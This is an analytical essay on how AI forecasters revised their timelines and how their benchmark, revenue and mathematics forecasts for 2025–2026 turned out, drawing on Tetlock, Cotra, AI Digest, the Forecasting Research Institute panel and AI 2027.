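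Revenue has been more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, nearly twice the survey's median forecast. In July 2026 Wiblin put OpenAI and Anthropic on course for more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Erdil had used Nvidia's revenue rather than theirs, and $20 trillion is still a hundred times $200 billion. But someone who dismisses benchmarks and trusts revenue has to take it seriously when revenue beats forecasts.

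Wiblin thinks the matter is open. In mid-2026, AI could often complete well-defined software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. But on AA-Briefcase, a new test of month-long office projects with thousands of disorganised files, the best model fully completed about 3% of tasks. Nobody had a measure that could show whether this gap was closing. People outside the AI companies also didn't know how much training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as programming, improves performance on tasks without such answers.

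Christiano, who had long expected gradual progress, was more alarmed. He wrote in March 2026 that events were around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, and that strong quantitative signs against the early arrival of transformative AI had disappeared. Their disappearance makes an early date harder to rule out, but it isn't positive evidence for one. Erdil is right that no benchmark measures the distant milestone. This implies a wide range of possible dates, but putting the median late also requires an argument that growth will slow.

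The results of the 2022 tournament do not support settling the dispute by trusting whoever has been most accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risks to humanity, and none was statistically significant. The test was weak, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI and the participants differed little in accuracy. It also concerned risks rather than dates.

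Other evidence on whether forecasting skill extends to the distant future is mixed. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years out. But Sempere also cites a 2023 study in which experts' 25-year forecasts of slowly changing political conditions earned a Brier score of 0.07, which is good, though slow change makes forecasting easier.

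### How experts excuse their misses

Tetlock's earlier research, described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, shows how seldom people follow Bayes' rule after a surprise. He collected experts' predictions over almost 20 years and had experts estimate how likely various outcomes were if their own view of the world was right and if a rival view was. He could then calculate from these estimates how much each expert should revise their confidence in their own view once the outcome was known.

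Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts revised their beliefs too little when events surprised them. Tetlock called experts who drew on many different ideas foxes, and those who explained most things with one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes made about 59% of the revision that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs made 19%. In the benchmark example, the probability of fast progress should rise from 30% to 75%, but a typical fox would stop at 57% and a typical hedgehog at 39%. Few experts had thought about how probable the outcome was if their rivals were right, which they needed to know to work out the right revision.

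Tetlock also catalogued the reasons that experts gave for not changing their minds. Most have equivalents in technology forecasting:

| Excuse | How it might sound | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| I was almost right | "One day earlier, the MATH record would still have been 6.9%" | Whether the next year's result showed the same error |
| Only my timing was off | "Driverless taxis did come in the end" | Whether the forecast was about a date, in which case timing was the whole question |
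| Something from outside interfered | "Nobody could have predicted a pandemic" | How much of the penalty disappears when the outside event is scored separately |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | "I did say 3%" | How often the forecaster's other 3% events happened |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to be too sceptical than to spread hype" | Whether the forecaster stated this aim before the result |

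Such excuses are sometimes sound. For example, most of the penalty for failing to predict an mRNA vaccine in 2020 came from the pandemic. But Tetlock was suspicious because experts used these arguments much more after they had been wrong. Those who had been right rarely said that they had nearly been wrong or that luck had helped them. A forecaster can guard against this bias by asking whether the same argument would have seemed convincing if it had counted against a successful forecast.

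### Ajeya Cotra's revision of 2022

Few forecasters have explained a revision as fully as Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she published a draft model of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

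Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, announced the change in Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. A reader asked Stein-Perlman to put the 15% in the headline too, in case people thought Cotra considered the world safe until 2040.

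Two years earlier Cotra had given only 15% by 2036. She worked out what the change to 35% implied by dividing the new odds by the old:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.05

The revision was right only if everything she had learned and thought since 2020 was about three times as probable in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Anyone can check an intuitive revision this way, by working out the ratio it implies and asking whether the evidence is that strong.

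Her most important reason was a change in what kind of system she thought was needed, not a missed forecast. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would soon develop the remaining abilities. Such a system also might not need to learn new skills efficiently, an ability she had expected to require very expensive training. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020.

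Cotra put the benchmark surprises near the bottom of her list. She thought they should shorten her timeline somewhat, but was unsure by how much. Some considerations, such as possible regulation and the need for enormous investment, pointed to a longer timeline, but she found them weaker. Most of the ten-year change therefore came from thinking harder about the milestone, which a forecaster can do without waiting for a surprise.

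Readers found some odd features by converting her timeline into yearly chances. She had also given a 10% chance by 2026. Along with 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, this meant 1.25 points a year in the late 2020s and more than 3 points a year after that, a dip that was hard to justify in the middle of an investment boom. And if transformative AI had not come by 2040, her figures left only a 20% chance of it in the following decade:

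(60 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 20%

One reply defended the later drop by arguing that spending on AI could not keep rising so fast beyond the 2040s. Another reader answered that nobody could date the slowdown so precisely, and that allowing for this uncertainty would smooth the curve.

Cotra also described two pressures on her judgement that were not evidence about AI. She was tempted to revise too little, because a large revision would make her earlier views look less reasonable. But she also felt pressure to shorten her timelines, because most of her friends expected AI soon and nearly all the criticism she heard was that her timelines were too long.

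The original model's biggest error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold one. Cotra had written in the original report that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one. Forecasters can use notes like that to decide what to check first when they revise.

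### Writing the next forecast

A forecaster can most easily prepare for a revision when writing the original forecast. If several trends are plausible, the forecaster can extrapolate each one separately and combine the results. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project makes separate forecasts from AI revenue, the length of tasks AI can do and how much AI speeds up programmers. It then takes a weighted average and explains the weights. The speed-up gets the most weight, partly because it is clearer what value would correspond to fully automated programming, although task length is easier to measure. When one trend fails, the forecaster can reduce its weight without starting again.

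Combining known trends does not protect a forecast against something that none of them includes. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 20% chance of 40 hours or more. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) records that within weeks she thought this forecast was much too low. Giving half the weight to the faster recent trend, which pointed to about 40 hours, would have helped only a little, raising the probability of exceeding that level from 20% to at least 25%.

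Keeping some probability in the tails lowers a forecast's score less than people may expect. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% of the weight to a distribution based on known trends and 10% to a very wide one. On an ordinary outcome, this lowers the logarithmic score by at most 0.11 compared with using the known trends alone. If an extreme result has a 0.1% chance under the known trends and a 20% chance under the wide distribution, the combined forecast gives it 2.1%. When that result happens, the score is −3.9 instead of −6.9.

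Forecasters can also say in advance what would make them revise. Wiblin has said he would change his mind considerably if AI-run shops began to make a profit and compete with human managers. (By July 2026, the bank balance of one such shop in San Francisco had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.) Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does the same for Anthropic's forecast. It defines the prediction precisely, sets out how events would have to unfold beforehand for it to be likely, and puts the chance of its coming true at about 6%.

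Writing down the probability of each sign under each hypothesis settles the size of the revision before anyone has a result to explain away. Here is what such a list might look like for the forecaster in the example, who now puts 75% on fast progress. The probabilities are again invented:

| Sign in the coming year | Chance if slow | Chance if fast | Fast progress if it happens | Fast progress if it doesn't |
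|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can do doubles within six months | 20% | 70% | 91% | 53% |
| An AI-run shop makes a profit | 2% | 10% | 94% | 73% |
| AI companies' revenue fails to double | 50% | 10% | 38% | 84% |

A profitable shop would be strong evidence, but its absence would mean almost nothing. If the list had only dramatic signs like this, the forecaster would never lengthen the timeline, so it also needs signs that would justify doing so. Because the signs are related, the forecaster should not apply all three revisions as if they were independent.

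Each sign needs a rule for deciding whether it has happened. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she was sure this prediction had failed, but *Hurtling through 2026* reports that the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

Revising on fixed dates also helps, because people who revise only when the news is exciting tend to miss the slowly accumulating evidence that nothing has happened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 and announced a tentative plan to revise every quarter, in whichever direction the evidence pointed.

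## Checking whether revised forecasts did better

By the end of 2023, forecasters had seen the MATH and MMLU results and had good reason to expect faster progress. Their later forecasts show whether they revised by the right amount. The best test is to compare the same people's accuracy before and after a revision, but few people have published enough forecasts for that. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different groups on different questions, during a period when AI progress was speeding up.

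### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast eleven outcomes for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Of these, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Three-quarters of participants saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

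Five of the questions were about benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

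Some respondents had help with the FrontierMath forecast, which looks almost perfect. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%, and AI Digest later added the new figures to the survey. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third out of the 421 respondents, had answered a week before the announcement. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she hadn't overestimated progress.

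On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the code a system starts with, and 1 means matching a strong human solution. The 1.13 result is less certain because it covers only five of the seven tasks and nobody had tested some of the strongest models, so the true record may have been higher.

Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. A few dozen explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common mistakes. Some said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins security contests might also be good at cyberattacks. Anthropic published one anyway, for a model that solved 32 of 39 tasks.

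Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies were working hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and could not explain why the score stopped near 80%. In log-odds, the median forecasts implied a gain of about 1.1 on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gains were 2.1 on Cybench and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters were roughly right about the average gain but did not foresee that Cybench would improve faster.

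AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is:

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

A forecaster who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The forecast about weapons was the worst, and respondents' explanations suggest why. A model qualified for the higher rating if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave much better help to somebody with basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and they seem to have been right, but OpenAI raised the rating because of the second.

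The largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey itself was partly to blame, because it gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI that was four months old. The total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had multiplied that by the same factor, the forecast would have been:

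16 ÷ 4.7 × 6.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

The old figure therefore explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it rose 4.8-fold. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

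The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less accurate than AI Digest's respondents on similar questions. Both groups forecast scores on FrontierMath, so their forecasts can be compared fairly directly, although the two surveys may not have counted the same test results. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI Digest's respondents, who had answered months earlier, expected 40% by the end of 2025. AI reached 40% by that date and 94% by September 2026.

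The panel was also too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts, made between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts.

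That error is smaller than it sounds, since the test had only 15 hard problems. One reader pointed out that the best systems had each solved one when the panel made its forecasts. The panel was in effect predicting about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. But that gap of three problems put the forecast for 2030 off by five years.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives software tasks to models and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts for the end of the year:

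- experts: 3.4 hours
- superforecasters: 3.5 hours
- public: 3 hours

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had almost reached the experts' forecast with more than seven months to go.

The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Earlier in April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had estimated a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the record by the end of the year would be:

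1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 6.4 hours

Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track. So the panel's low forecast came partly from assuming the recent trend would slow.

Some of the difference between the two surveys is probably due to who took part. The panel's experts include leading scientists, economists and policy researchers, while AI Digest mainly attracted people who already expected rapid progress. Because progress was rapid, that expectation helped their forecasts, whether or not they had good reasons for it.

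The methods differed too. AI Digest asked once about a single deadline roughly a year away, and gave respondents starting figures, some of which were out of date. The panel answers new questions every month on subjects from robotics to hiring, often for several dates as far ahead as 2040. Todd described his own answers as rushed. Forecasting 2026, 2030 and 2040 together may also encourage people to spread progress evenly over the years and so predict too little for 2026.

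Another difference is that AI Digest's respondents were forecasting 2025, while the panel was mostly forecasting 2026, when AI improved faster. Nobody knows whether the same 421 people would have done as well a year later.

### Two forecasters who marked their own work

Cotra's forecasts suggest that revised forecasts might not have done better. When she reviewed her 2025 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach only $17 billion. Her benchmark forecasts for 2026 were instead too low. Within weeks she considered her forecast for METR's time horizon much too low, and by September AI had passed the score of about 80% that she expected on FrontierMath at the end of the year. Somebody who had responded to the 2025 results by lowering every benchmark forecast would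 have done worse.

Her median forecast for December 2026 was annualized revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies. She called this a roughly fivefold increase, but five times $30.5 billion is more than $150 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so the final figure will probably be well above her median, though it may still fall below her 80th percentile of $300 billion. Leaving that much room above the median protected her better than a slight adjustment to the median could have.

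Todd's review covers 18 months. For three of the five formal forecasts he discusses, the result fell within his stated range or was on course to. For the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected much slower progress than occurred. By the end of 2025 he had stopped hedging between the old trend and the faster one, and he reports that his forecasts then became more accurate. This is the clearest case of a successful revision in the record, but he judged his own accuracy, on very few questions, and almost any revision towards faster progress would have helped at the time.

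Todd also compared groups of forecasters and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thought people would have done well to expect that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. But leaders have reasons to sound optimistic about their own products, and the same rule would have failed badly for robotaxis. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the economy as a whole.

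By spring 2026, superforecasters had also changed, and on one question they no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Both groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were probably still too cautious.

### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters who predict a distant event usually have to wait years to learn whether they were right. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, can be checked sooner because it also describes what should happen along the way. Its lead writers were Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a superforecaster with a top ranking in a RAND forecasting project. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The writers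 presented this as the most likely single course of events, though their median dates were later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means exactly on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. To see what that implies, take the start of 2027, which is 21 months after publication:

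21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

AI would then take over programming in about December 2027 and become superintelligent in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The results varied a good deal from one measure to another:

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
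| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure is 58–66% if every category gets equal weight. If every prediction gets equal weight instead, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The time-horizon forecast has two grades because the original graph contained an error. Progress matched the trend the writers meant to show (1.04) but fell well behind the one they drew (0.66).

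An essay on Second Thoughts argued that 65% was too generous. The figure relied on benchmarks and data centres, but the speed-up AI gave to software research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. That speed-up matters most because the scenario's rapid finish depends on AI improving AI. One of the scenario's writers answered that revenue, a measure of real usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for its leading company.

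By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their preliminary estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. Under the simple calculation above, that moves the predicted date for the automation of programming earlier, to August 2027.

### Revising in both directions

The scenario's writers have also revised their own timelines several times. Their milestones include an automated coder, which is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI.

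| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario has full automation of coding early in 2027 |
| December 2025 | New model puts that milestone 3–5 years later than the old model did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 |

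AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the December delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before programming was fully automated. The April change came from new evidence about coding. The time horizon METR measures was growing faster than the group had assumed, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

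Then, in autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which agrees with a simple calculation:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

This put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given an acceleration that large by November less than a 4% chance. If METR's central estimate is right, that forecast missed.

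METR's figure is an estimate, however, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI is still responsible for 80% of it, AI's contribution is only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in two ways. They first kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, and in those runs the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule, but it assumes the model is sound, and the new estimate had a probability below 4% under the model, which is a reason to doubt that. They therefore also used several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of these methods depend on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own productivity.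 The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Its dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

It is too early to score any of these dates. But the December 2025 revision lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research, the factor that mattered most, and if METR is right, that estimate should have been raised. In February this factor was the furthest behind schedule, but nine months later it appeared to be ahead. A year of slow progress on one measure was weak evidence about the next year, especially for a process expected to speed itself up.

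Forecasters can reasonably move their dates later after one result and earlier after another. Repeatedly moving them in the same direction suggests slow updating. Forecasters who revise in both directions also publish their reasons, so an outsider can see which assumption failed.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics provides a case that forecasters had not studied when they revised their methods. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. On 19 July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, unsolved since 1939, according to Fortune (2026). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow.

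On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42% of them. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14 others.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. On the same day as the proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger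 Navier–Stokes result. Three days later, according to *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026), Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field.

Forecasters had not expected this. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a result like the one on Navier–Stokes. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He now calls that forecast "woefully off", although 7% is slightly above the one-in-twenty threshold for a miss. Specialists were surprised even in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had previously considered one of OpenAI's results "complete science fiction".

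To find out whether progress jumped, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) cites the same analysis but equates those six months with a shorter period, about 25 years of progress. It also quotes a count for the top 300, of which 95 were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI.

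Both estimates are well above the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, and well below the hundred it requires for a large one. The choice of measure matters here too, because counting problems gives a famous conjecture the same weight as an obscure one, and the Riemann hypothesis alone might matter more than many of the others combined. AI did not simply collect easy counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

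The jump in the number of open problems solved by AI resembles the first flight across the Atlantic. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years, but only on problems that people had already solved, so a chart of open problems showed almost no progress. The count rose abruptly once the models were good enough for research. A forecaster who followed FrontierMath scores had a better chance of predicting this than one who counted solved conjectures.

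Scale also made a large difference. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved about 234:

0.63 × 372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 6%

A forecaster could therefore have been right that AI would probably fail on any particular problem and still have been astonished by how many it solved. In August, a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's success rate on open conjectures was at most 1–5%. Even a 1% success rate on 4,000 problems gives 40 solutions. Leech and colleagues report that each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which was little enough for OpenAI to try all 4,000.

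### Did the mathematics results come out of nowhere?

Forecasters had early signs of AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2025, the day after GPT-5.2 appeared, a blogger predicted in AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* that AI would eventually conquer the whole subject. The post cited a new paper in which the model had solved an open problem and people had mainly checked and written up the answer. When Epoch AI introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems in early 2026, it wrote in *FrontierMath* that AI was likely to solve problems no human had solved soon. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *AI for mathematics* that by late March, AI had helped solve about 50 of the problems Erdős left behind and one from Epoch AI's new benchmark.

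Some signs were weaker than they look now. The website that tracks Erdős's problems marked 111 of them as solved between January 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026), or five to six a month, so another 50 over several months would not have stood out in the totals. Some problems had also been solved years earlier without anyone updating the site, and Epoch AI noted that it was hard to tell how much effort people had put into the ones AI solved.

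Insiders knew more than the public. An internal model produced the unit distance result, and OpenAI had the October results before anyone else. But insiders were probably ahead by months at most. In August, the commenter on Understanding AI reported that an OpenAI researcher had said attempts on the Millennium Prize problems had failed. A month later, the company had solved one. Insiders who were unsure in August can't have been hiding the answer from survey respondents in December 2024.

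For forecasts made from mid-2025 onwards, the best explanation is that people saw the signs and discounted them, and written evidence supports this. Todd knew about FrontierMath, but he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". As late as August 2026, The Decoder wrote that the hardest problems remained out of reach, which was true at the time but gave little idea of what would happen in September.

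The researchers who answered in December 2024 had a better excuse. Models had still struggled with high-school mathematics in the middle of that year, and FrontierMath scores had barely begun to rise, so they could reasonably have thought a solution within two years unlikely. A median forecast of thirty years is harder to justify, because AI had already been beating forecasts in mathematics since 2022.

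### Habits that went with accuracy

The more accurate forecasters mostly began with the recent trend and departed from it only for a specific reason. People who underestimated Cybench often wrote about how hard the test was, and the panel assumed slower growth in time horizons than METR had recently measured. Todd did well on time horizons after he stopped hedging towards the older trend. But trends were not enough to forecast revenue, which grew faster than the two- or threefold rise that many people extrapolated.

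Checking the starting point helped too. An out-of-date figure explains a good part of the revenue error, and the date people answered affected their FrontierMath forecasts. On the weapons question, respondents needed to consider both ways the rating could rise. In mathematics, they needed to consider how many problems a company would try as well as how likely it was to solve each one.

Expecting fast progress is less clearly a skill. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Optimism also led people to misjudge SWE-bench Verified and public concern. If AI had slowed down in 2025, the forecasts of the panel's cautious experts might have looked better than those of AI Digest's volunteers.

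There are too few results to settle much. In AI Digest's survey, the outcomes of five of the seven numerical questions were above the median forecast and two were below. If each outcome was equally likely to land on either side, independently of the others, five or more would land above it about 23% of the time. The split also includes FrontierMath and RE-Bench, where the median forecast was almost exactly right.

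The panel's record looks more one-sided, because progress was faster than most panellists expected on all five of its near-term questions that Todd discusses (FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons, revenue and the share of work done with AI). If the questions were independent, that would happen about 3% of the time. But better models raise all five together, and Todd picked these questions from the many that the panel has answered. Only Todd, Cotra and the AI 2027 writers have published detailed accounts of how their revised forecasts turned out, and of those revisions only Todd's clearly improved the next forecasts.
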